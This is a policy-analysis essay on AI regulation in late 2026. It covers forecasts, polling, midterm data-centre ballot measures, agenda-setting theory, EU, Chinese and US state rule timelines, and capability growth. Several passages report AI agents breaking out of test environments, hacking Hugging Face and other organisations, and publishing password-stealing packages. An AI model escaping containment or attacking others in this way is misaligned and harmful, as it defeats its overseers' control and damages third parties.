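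Barnett answered that there was little point in predicting what would happen without advocates, since they would certainly keep working. That is a fair defence of his forecast, but he also used the forecast to advise people worried about AI risk to do less public campaigning and more work on the quality of the rules. If campaigning was part of why the rules were likely, people who took his advice would make the forecast less likely to come true. Schubert had warned in 2016 that optimistic predictions can defeat themselves just as pessimistic ones can.

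### Who was right about the years after 2023?

Some commenters also warned that the trend could stall or reverse, and in 2025 it did. Trump revoked Biden's order in January and replaced it with one meant to remove barriers to AI development. In February the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had endorsed at a summit in Paris. The evidence that spring favored the commenters over Barnett.

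The situation looks different at the end of 2026. Three states have frontier safety laws, and AI was an issue in the midterms. Schubert's point about novel harms has also held up fairly well. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four months later members of Congress were still promoting bills on rogue agents.

Yudkowsky was right that the signs would remain arguable. Trump says he is completely in favour of superintelligence, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban it permanently and treat AI development as a national emergency. But Yudkowsky also expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep dismissing fears of total destruction until the end, and several have instead taken those fears seriously. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, according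 to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Governments also did not need common knowledge before acting. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, though its members surely didn't all agree on when AGI would arrive. A legislator can support incident reports just in case. The lack of agreement still matters a great deal for a pause on development, which would have much greater downsides.

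Barnett was therefore roughly right about the direction but too confident that the path would be smooth. His numerical forecast is still open, and the audits in SB 315 don't settle it, because a company's own safety framework may not contain good tests for deception. Even a rule that required such tests might not solve deception. One critic bet on Barnett's side while expecting deception in AI models to remain mostly unsolved in 2035.

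### How much attention are officials paying?

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research and policy, tracks official activity in its yearly AI Index. The figures on mentions in legislatures are from its *Policy and Governance*, and the rest are from its *AI Index Report 2026*.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI | 18 in 2022; 131 in 2023 | 102 in 2025 | People testifying on any AI subject |
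| Mentions of AI in legislatures | 1,557 in 2023 | 1,889 in 2024 | Mentions in the proceedings of 75 countries |
| AI laws passed by US states | Fewer than 10 in 2020 | 150 in 2025 | Laws whose final text contains "artificial intelligence" |
| US federal AI regulations | 1 in 2016 | 58 in 2025 | Agency rules and presidential orders |

Congressional attention to AI jumped in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2025, when federal policy had turned against regulation, it was still more than five times its 2022 level. So policy reversed without much loss of interest in AI, but more of the officials in charge saw AI as an industry to promote.

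None of these series separates support for regulation from opposition to it. The 58 federal regulations, 28 of them issued by the White House, include Trump's January 2025 order to remove barriers to AI. Similarly, a senator who calls AI safety a hoax adds to the count of mentions.

The series don't isolate severe risk either. Stanford HAI sorts the hearing witnesses into twelve subjects, including health, energy and finance, but has no category for catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The largest category, general AI governance, had 113 witnesses from 2017 to 2025. Only two of the AI laws that states passed in 2025, California's and New York's, were comprehensive frontier safety laws, or about 1% of Stanford's total.

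The changing mix of witnesses bears on Barnett's first reason, that politicians listen to experts. Academics fell from 26% of witnesses in the Congress of 2017–18 to 15% in the current one, and government officials fell from 35% to 10%. Industry rose from 13% to 37%, and all other witnesses, including those from nonprofits, rose from 26% to 38%. Companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models best, but they also have money at stake.

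The tables stop in 2025, so they miss 2026, when attention to severe risk probably rose the most. In September 2026 the UN Security Council held a briefing on AI, and the United States and China agreed to begin a dialogue about it, though neither step obliges developers to do anything. Crowell & Moring's survey of the next Congress lists seven bills or policy frameworks under frontier model safety alone. One of them, a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

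The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is a more modest sign, since it has only a little over two dozen members, about 6% of the House. Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, chair it with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran. Lau and colleagues report that it also plans to act as a rapid-response group, using members' contacts in industry and intelligence to find out why an AI system failed and to inform Congress. That could be useful in the first days after an accident, when few legislators will know whom to call.

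### What are voters worried about?

The poll result most closely related to severe risk is about the speed of AI development. In an AP-NORC survey from September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". The Associated Press also reports that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. But someone can think AI is moving too fast because of job losses, and people will agree that many things are priorities when a pollster suggests them.

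Salience, the weight an issue has compared with others, is harder to measure than opinion. In *The Coming AI Backlash* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Chris McGuire cites polling in which 46% of voters viewed AI negatively and 26% positively. He also notes that AI didn't appear on Gallup's latest list of the issues most important to voters, so few people would have named it as the country's main problem, even though it was unpopular.

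The November exit polls seem to show a big change. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Advocates will quote that figure for years, but it deserves some caution.

The question combined AI and data centres, so a voter angry about nearby construction counts the same as one afraid of losing control of AI. Voters could also call any number of issues major. In the exit poll reported by CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten said that government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said so of the cost of living, which makes the 56% for AI and data centres much less impressive. When voters had to pick the most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

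The uncertainty is about what people meant by their answers, so better sampling wouldn't fix it. Election surveys can already have very large samples and little sampling error. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026), for example, uses a survey of tens of thousands of voters with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points.

The local ballot measures are firmer evidence, because voters were deciding something. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures in 10 states. Voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, slightly fewer than the "over 40" Crowell & Moring gave. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where residents rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Many of the measures are narrower than a ban. Some apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts, and others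 last only 180 days.

Most people who oppose data centres give local reasons. The researchers who ran an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 65% opposed having one built in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, which is a much broader category than fear of a catastrophe.

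Political campaigns responded to voters' anger about data centres. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that candidates and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres by early September. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) attributes the turn in public opinion to electricity rates, water use and doubts about the jobs on offer. Limits on data centres could slow AI development a little by making computing power scarcer. But a company that is refused a permit in one town can build elsewhere, and the refusal doesn't make its models safer.

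Children's safety is another concern, and legislators have found it easier to act on. Utah regulated mental health chatbots in March 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots that October. Both laws require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and California's also requires safety measures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

These concerns overlap to some extent. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good and that those voters opposed local data centres. Some politicians also combine the issues. William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development. Someone trying to predict a frontier safety law should count voters like his as possible allies without assuming they are already persuaded.

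### Does attention lead to laws?

The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic reason for doubt in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He argued that public interest in many problems goes through a five-stage cycle. At first, only experts and interest groups care about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving it quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest falls as they become discouraged, bored or threatened. Finally, another issue takes over, though the original problem may be as bad as ever.

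Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people weren't suffering from it directly, if it arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it wasn't exciting enough to hold the public's interest. Severe AI risk meets the first two conditions. It probably doesn't meet the third, since stories about machines escaping human control have entertained people for a century.

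The first surge of attention to AI fits Downs's account quite well. Alarm rose in 2023, and by 2025 concern about the costs of regulation, above all falling behind China, dominated federal policy. The cycle doesn't explain why alarm returned within a year or so. The likely reason is that AI, unlike poverty or pollution, gains new abilities every few months, which keeps giving the public new reasons to worry.

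Downs also argued that the agencies and programmes governments create while interest is high usually survive after it falls. They keep working on the problem, which then gets more attention on average than it did before the public discovered it. A short burst of attention can therefore matter for decades if a law passes during it, but otherwise little may remain by the time public interest returns.

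Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a different account in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They observed that American policy on most subjects barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal at once, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. During the quiet periods, a small group of legislators, officials and companies controls the subject. The group keeps control as long as outsiders accept its description of the issue, for example that nuclear power is cheap and clean. If critics can replace that description with another, for example that nuclear power is dangerous, they can take the issue to courts, state governments or other committees, where the original group has less influence. Each success draws in more critics, which makes further change more likely.

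How people see an issue when attention rises therefore matters as much as the amount of attention. Baumgartner and Jones found that enthusiastic governments tend to create institutions that support an industry, as Congress did for civilian nuclear power in the 1950s, while a wave of criticism tends to break up those arrangements. American AI policy has seen both enthusiasm and criticism. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. By November 2026, critics of the industry had turned, as the theory would predict, to places where the White House and its allies had less control, and were winning in state legislatures and town referendums.

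In later work, Jones and Baumgartner found the same pattern in federal budgets. From one year to the next, most programmes' budgets changed very little and a few changed enormously, with fewer moderate changes than a normal distribution would produce. They explained this by friction. Holding a hearing is easy, so hearings follow events fairly closely, but passing a law requires many people to agree, so pressure can build for years with no visible result and then produce a large change.

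This is a good reason not to extrapolate from recent output. Suppose Congress passes no frontier safety law for nine years and a major one in the tenth. A forecaster who predicted every year that Congress would do the same as the year before would be right nine times out of ten but would miss the major law. But the theory explains sudden changes afterwards much better than it predicts when they will happen, because it is equally consistent with a deadlock that will last and one that is about to break.

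In the recent American record, attention to AI has only loosely predicted legislation. Congress heard from far more witnesses on AI after 2022 but passed no comprehensive law on frontier developers. It did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. The harm that law addresses had identifiable victims, and the law placed few demands on the companies that build frontier models. Rising attention therefore makes it more likely that Congress will pass some law on AI, but it is a much weaker predictor of whether that law will address severe risk.

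### Can there be too much attention?

Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that once an aspect of AI becomes a major political issue, its fate depends more on the public mood than on the merits of any policy. He therefore disagrees with advocates of regulation, who usually treat public attention as good news. He expects voters to blame AI for unemployment whatever the real reason, and politicians to attach AI to causes they already supported. On his account, Sanders's long fight against corporate power led him to support a pause, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley's opposition to big technology companies led him to attack AI developers.

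The pressure for regulation would then depend on how unhappy people are about the economy or culture, and on whether blaming AI remains a convenient way for politicians to talk about those problems. Neither has much to do with how dangerous AI models are. A recession could bring strict AI rules when the models were fairly safe, and a boom could remove the pressure just as they became dangerous.

Leicht thinks a coalition like the one that defeated the federal ban on state AI laws is better at stopping policies than at designing them. Its members ranged from Nashville musicians to people who fear extinction. They agreed that the ban was bad, which was enough to defeat it in July 2025, but they didn't agree on what should replace it. He therefore wants advocates to keep subjects that need precise rules, including frontier safety, out of public attention while compromise is still possible. For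 subjects that will become prominent anyway, such as job losses, he wants them to prepare good policies in advance for politicians to adopt.

The midterms support Leicht's diagnosis. Voters unhappy about prices and corruption also voted against data centres, and the local rules they approved do almost nothing about severe risk. His advice to stay quiet is harder to defend. Frontier safety was a minor issue for voters in 2024 and 2025, yet Congress didn't pass a careful compromise. Leicht partly blames companies for such failures, because an industry that appears to oppose every rule gives its critics a reason to go to the public. His advice may also have come too late, since spending by both sides in the midterms made AI policy a public fight.

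Nat Purser, whose organisation wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, told Associated Press that she is more optimistic about federal regulation than she was a year ago, partly because the public has become more engaged. She and Leicht could both be right, because she is talking about whether a law passes and he is mostly talking about how good it would be. To use invented numbers, if high public attention raises the chance of a law from 20% to 40% but cuts the chance that such a law is well designed from 60% to 40%, the overall chance of a good law rises from 12% to 16% and the chance of a bad one rises from 8% to 24%. Someone who thinks a bad law would do little harm should welcome the attention. Leicht would rather have less of it, because he fears that heavy-handed rules would lead companies to keep their most powerful systems for internal use, where the public has less say over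 them.

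## What have governments put into force so far, and how long did it take?

At the start of December 2026, binding rules on frontier AI developers apply in the European Union and California, and laws in New York and Illinois will take effect on 1 January 2027. The US Congress has passed no such law. China has had binding rules on AI services since 2022, though most of them concern what the services show people. Britain has promised a law but hasn't produced one.

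The table counts months from the day a government published a draft or a legislator filed a bill. The enactment date is the date of signature or, in China, the date on the final rules.

| Measure | Proposed | Enacted | Duties begin | First known enforcement | Months to enactment | Months to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 21 Apr 2021 | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2025 | Information requests, Aug 2026 | 38 | 51 |
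| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | 21 Apr 2021 | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Dec 2027 (was 2 Aug 2026) | Not yet possible | 38 | 79 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems in products | 21 Apr 2021 | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2028 (was 2 Aug 2027) | Not yet possible | 38 | 87 |
| EU AI Omnibus | 19 Nov 2025 | 8 Jul 2026 | 27 Jul 2026 | None known | 8 | 8 |
| China: recommendation algorithms | 27 Aug 2021 | 31 Dec 2021 | 1 Mar 2022 | No clear first case | 4 | 6 |
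| China: deepfakes | 28 Jan 2022 | 25 Nov 2022 | 10 Jan 2023 | No clear first case | 10 | 11 |
| China: generative AI | 11 Apr 2023 | 10 Jul 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | No clear first case | 3 | 4 |
| China: human-like AI services | 27 Dec 2025 | 2026 | 15 Jul 2026 | No clear first case | Under 7 | 7 |
| California SB 53 | 7 Jan 2025 | 29 Sep 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | None known | 9 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | 5 Mar 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 1 Jan 2027 | Not yet possible | 9 | 22 |
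| US Executive Order 14110 | No public draft | 30 Oct 2023 | Jan 2024 | None; revoked 20 Jan 2025 | 0 | 3 |
| UK frontier AI bill | Promised 17 Jul 2024 | No | No | No | 28 so far | 28 so far |

### Why did the EU take five years?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the original draft covered AI systems built for a particular purpose, and that lawmakers later added duties for general-purpose models in response to ChatGPT. The 51 months in the table therefore overstate how long Europe took to regulate these models. The first duties on them took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

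The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the political deal between the Council and the European Parliament to 9 December 2023. That was almost exactly halfway between the proposal and August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Formal votes, publication and phasing in took up the second half. The act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, and "entered into force" on 1 August. In EU law that phrase means only that the phase-in period has begun, and developers of general-purpose models had no duties under the act for another year.

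For a further year, nobody could enforce the developers' duties. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the models, spent that year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says these talks are still its first choice. If they fail, the office can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn from the market.

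The office began using its powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. These requests hardly count as enforcement, because they come before formal proceedings and may lead to nothing.

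Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed people, that the Commission plans to open proceedings against both companies in December or January over incidents in which their agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent questions and is assessing the answers.

The European Commission used an older law to act on AI seven months before its AI Act powers over general-purpose models became available. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, after X's Grok tool produced sexualised images of people, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Forecasts of when a government will respond to AI should therefore include what it can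 do under existing laws.

### What did the Omnibus delay?

The AI Act's longest list of duties applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments in November 2025, and the final version delayed those duties by 16 months. The duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products were delayed by a year. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows the amendments entering into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

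The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. Even a date set years ahead means little if nobody finishes the work the law depends on.

The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applied. Companies had been required to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. But the package added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

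The Omnibus did not change the start dates of the rules for general-purpose models. That may be because those rules cover few companies, one central office supervises them, and most of the developers had already signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The high-risk rules, which the Omnibus delayed, apply to companies across the economy and need authorities in 27 countries. For someone worried about severe risk, delaying the high-risk rules is better than delaying the general-purpose ones, because the high-risk rules mostly concern discrimination and product safety.

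### How did California and New York get their laws?

California enacted a frontier AI safety law on its second attempt. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Among other things, it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The law that passed, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes it as a "pared-back successor" that draws on a June 2025 report by a state working group.

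The 12 months in the table are one of three defensible figures. Wiener's bill began with whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing power, and he added the main transparency duties in July 2025, less than six months before they took effect. But the argument over what a frontier law should contain started with SB 1047, and counting from that bill gives 23 months. I would not call any of these slow for a legislature, but a forecaster who saw only the last six months would badly underestimate how much preparation the law took.

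California does not appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53 so far. The lack of penalties is weak evidence that developers are complying, because many serious incidents don't have to be reported. LawAI points out that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require physical harm to have already occurred. An agent that escapes its test environment and hacks another company often wouldn't count. After the breach at Hugging Face in July 2026, a state executive order called for recommendations on widening the definition.

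New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but a different version takes effect in January. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December and wrote in an accompanying memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and that she had agreed on changes with lawmakers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed those changes on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

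The changes cut the maximum penalty for a developer's first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also replaced a test based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, and delayed enforcement until January 2027. New York kept some features that California lacks. For example, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

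### How many state AI laws concern severe risk?

The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) became law. CCIA wants Congress to override state AI laws, so a high count helps its case. But Stanford HAI, which has no such stake, counted 150 laws, so CCIA doesn't seem to have exaggerated. The totals differ because there is no agreed definition of an AI law.

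Apart from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, most of these laws deal with narrower or more familiar harms. In the weeks around SB 53's signing, for instance, Newsom signed or vetoed more than a dozen other bills on subjects such as companion chatbots, algorithmic pricing and deepfakes, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

The 12% success rate is also a poor basis for forecasting whether a frontier bill will pass. Legislators in many states introduce near-identical bills on popular subjects, and few people oppose a ban on deepfake pornography. All three frontier laws so far came from Democratic states, so they are a poor guide to what other states will do.

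The US federal government has put much less into force. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated in June, describes dozens of active AI bills in Congress and one enacted law, the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images.

### What has China regulated?

Each of the main AI rules from China's Cyberspace Administration took effect four to eleven months after its public draft. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to let users switch off personalised suggestions. The deepfake rules require labels on synthetic media that could mislead people. The generative AI measures took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release and make providers responsible for what their public chatbots produce, including politically forbidden content. The newest rules cover services that imitate a human companion, mainly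 because of concerns about emotional dependence and harm to children.

None of these rules is mainly about catastrophic misuse or loss of control, but they do give the state a working system of supervision. Services that can influence public opinion have to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The first large group of chatbots opened to the Chinese public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the generative AI measures took effect. Because much of this control comes before release, whether anyone has been fined yet is a poor test of whether the rules have any force.

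China's agencies have moved quickly on AI, but its legislature has not. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a general AI law, but the 2025 plan did not. The agencies do revise their rules in response to public comment. The April 2023 draft on generative AI would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate and given them three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. The final version asked providers to take effective measures to improve the data's accuracy, dropped the three-month limit, and exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public.

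### What happened to national action in America and Britain?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was the closest the federal government has come to a binding rule on frontier developers. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national security, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department had 90 days to begin requiring the reports, and the White House announced in January 2024 that the department had done so. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly.

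The department never finished the regulation. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, so it lasted just under 15 months. If the department had issued a final rule in time, the new administration would probably have needed a slower process to remove it. Repealing a statute would have required Congress to act.

Britain, by contrast, has built technical expertise without passing a law. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models before release but relies on companies' cooperation. In the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. The government's September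 2026 update on AI still listed no bill on frontier AI.

Britain's delay is due to ministers not choosing to introduce a bill. The number of people who could block one doesn't explain the delay, since Labour has had a large majority in the House of Commons throughout.

### Which governments move fastest?

Executives acting alone have moved fastest. Biden's order imposed duties three months after it was signed, and China's four agency rules took a median of about six and a half months to go from draft to duties in force. California took 12 months and New York took 22. The EU took 51 months even for the part of the AI Act that it didn't delay.

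The difference in speed between China and the democracies is smaller than people often suppose, at least for American states. California took nine months to enact SB 53, and China took ten to finalise its deepfake rules. New York took longer, but most of the extra time fell between the law's enactment and its start date.

The EU's speed also varies, since it took 38 months to enact the AI Act but only eight to enact the Omnibus, with the same institutions and 27 governments. The Omnibus had a narrower subject and a hard deadline, because the high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August if negotiators had failed to agree. The AI Act had to settle questions that no large jurisdiction had settled before, such as which uses of AI to ban. A government's type therefore explains only part of its speed, which also depends on how much a bill tries to cover and what happens if nobody agrees.

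This makes a narrow federal law on frontier developers look more feasible than the EU's five years would suggest. Congress could copy much of the text from the states. The bill would still have to get past a filibuster and a veto, which California and the European Parliament don't face in the same form.

### Do fast rules last?

How quickly a measure was adopted is a weak guide to how long it will last. The two fastest in the table were China's generative AI measures, which took four months and have been in force for more than three years, and Biden's order, which took three months and was revoked within fifteen. The AI Act took more than three years to negotiate, and its high-risk duties were still postponed before anyone had to comply with them.

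Who can reverse a rule, and whether power is likely to change hands, seems to be a better predictor of whether it lasts. Biden's order took only a president's signature to issue, and his successor revoked it the same way. China's agencies could undo their rules just as easily, but the same party has stayed in charge and still wants them. Opponents of SB 53 would have to persuade California's legislature to repeal it, win in court or get Congress to override it, and the president's order to challenge state AI laws hasn't removed it so far.

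However, most of the evidence is too recent to support confident conclusions. SB 53 has applied for 11 months, less time than Biden's order lasted, and the EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied for 16 months. Neither has yet faced a new government determined to get rid of it. The Chinese rules, which were made faster, have lasted longest partly because they started first.

### How often do rules change before they apply?

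The table has ten sets of duties, not counting the Omnibus and Britain's unwritten bill. Governments delayed or weakened three of them after enacting them but before they took effect: both groups of high-risk duties in Europe, and New York's law. Excluding China, that is three of six. The US order isn't among the three because its reporting duty had already begun when Trump revoked it.

Other well-known AI rules have also changed before they applied. Colorado postponed its 2024 AI Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. California moved its AI Transparency Act, which requires tools for detecting AI-generated media, from January to August 2026. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with a Biden-era rule on chip exports, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Adding these cases to the ten would overstate the rate of change,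 since people remember them because something went wrong. As a rough guess, between a quarter and a half of a democratic government's ambitious AI rules will change before they apply.

Most of the changed rules were enacted long before their first duties took effect. The wait was more than two years for Europe's high-risk rules, 20 months for Colorado's and 15 months for California's AI Transparency Act. The unchanged rules usually started quickly, within two months for China's first three sets and three months for SB 53. A long wait gives opponents time to organise, and new officials may take office before it ends, as happened even during the chip rule's four-month wait. But legislators also allow more time for the rules that are hardest to follow, and those would attract opposition even with a shorter wait. New York doesn't fit the pattern, because the governor settled on a weaker law when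 she signed the original.

Europe's duties on general-purpose models still took effect after a wait of nearly 14 months, so a long wait is a warning sign but doesn't mean a rule will fail. On this evidence, the independent audits required by Illinois's SB 315, which start 18 months after the governor signed it, are less likely to take effect as planned than the incident reports, which start in January.

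### How far did AI advance in the meantime?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon". Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at three and a half minutes.

GPT-4 was still among the best models when EU negotiators reached their deal that December. By the time the Commission could enforce the rules in August 2026, METR had measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at a time horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 250 times GPT-4's. SB 53 took effect more quickly, so horizons grew less in the meantime. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after Wiener introduced the bill, had a horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5, released five weeks before the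 law took effect, had a horizon of a little over five hours.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a legal process that takes *t* months. In January, METR estimated that the horizon of models released since 2023 doubles every 131 days, or about 4.3 months. At that rate, the factor is about 2 for China's generative AI measures, 7 for SB 53 and 34 for New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act's factor is about five times SB 53's because its process takes ten months longer. With METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, the RAISE Act's factor falls to about 9, so the result depends heavily on which trend continues.

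These multiples don't measure how much danger has increased. METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear goals, a 50% success rate is far from reliable, and METR doesn't trust measurements above 16 hours made with its current tasks. It also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. More importantly, a law doesn't become 34 times worse because models can do longer tasks. A duty to report dangerous incidents is at least as useful, and probably more useful, when models are more capable.

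The wording of the rules goes out of date. The EU wrote its definition of a serious incident for AI systems and never adapted it when it added rules for models. The definition covers deaths, disrupted infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and LawAI explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition would leave out the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission has tried to fix this with non-binding guidelines that also cover serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal passwords.

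California has a similar problem with its threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack exceeded it. If it didn't, SB 53's reporting duty wouldn't have applied, however much harm the model did. LawAI recommends attaching the duty to the developer instead, so that it covers all of a company's models, and letting the state's emergency agency add new kinds of reportable incident without another bill.

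## Do accidents and crises make governments act?

A disaster can push a law through in weeks after years of failure, but most disasters don't. Much depends on whether someone has already written a proposal and whether blocking it has become too politically damaging for its opponents. The United States had two AI shocks in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, and a major scandal hit the chipmaker Nvidia in November. By early December, Congress was close to tightening chip exports but had passed no safety rules for frontier developers.

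### How does a crisis turn into a law?

John Kingdon gave the best-known account of when governments act in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people involved in US health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He described three processes that run mostly independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a crisis. Specialists write and revise proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power takes an interest. Elections, new appointments and changes in the public mood alter what politicians are willing to do. When all three line up, a policy window opens, and people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs try to get their existing proposals adopted as solutions to the problem.

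Policy windows soon close. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, or they may fail once and give up. A key supporter may leave office. Sometimes nobody has a workable proposal, and by the time someone writes one, attention has moved on. Kingdon also thought a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It usually has to confirm a worry that officials already had, or similar events have to follow it.

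In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. He called these events "potential" because many change nothing.

Birkland compared congressional hearings and news coverage after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, an organised community of scientists and engineers used the hearings to argue for safer buildings. No such community existed for hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the problem was instead that critics and the industry were both well organised. Critics said the accident proved that reactors were dangerous, while the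 industry said its safety systems had worked. AI now resembles nuclear power more than earthquakes, since both sides have money and advocates ready to interpret any accident.

### Which laws followed disasters?

The table gives four US laws that followed a shock, with what people had prepared beforehand.

| Shock | Law | Time between them | Prepared beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1962: Americans learn how narrowly they avoided thalidomide | Drug amendments, 10 October 1962 | 3 months | Senator Estes Kefauver's bill of April 1961 |
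| 24 March 1989: *Exxon Valdez* oil spill | Oil Pollution Act, 18 August 1990 | 17 months | Liability bills that had stalled for over a decade |
| 11 September 2001: terrorist attacks | USA PATRIOT Act, 26 October 2001 | 45 days | Surveillance powers that officials had sought in the 1990s |
| 15 September 2008: Lehman Brothers fails | Dodd-Frank Act, 21 July 2010 | 22 months | A 2007 proposal for a consumer agency; a Treasury plan of March 2008 |

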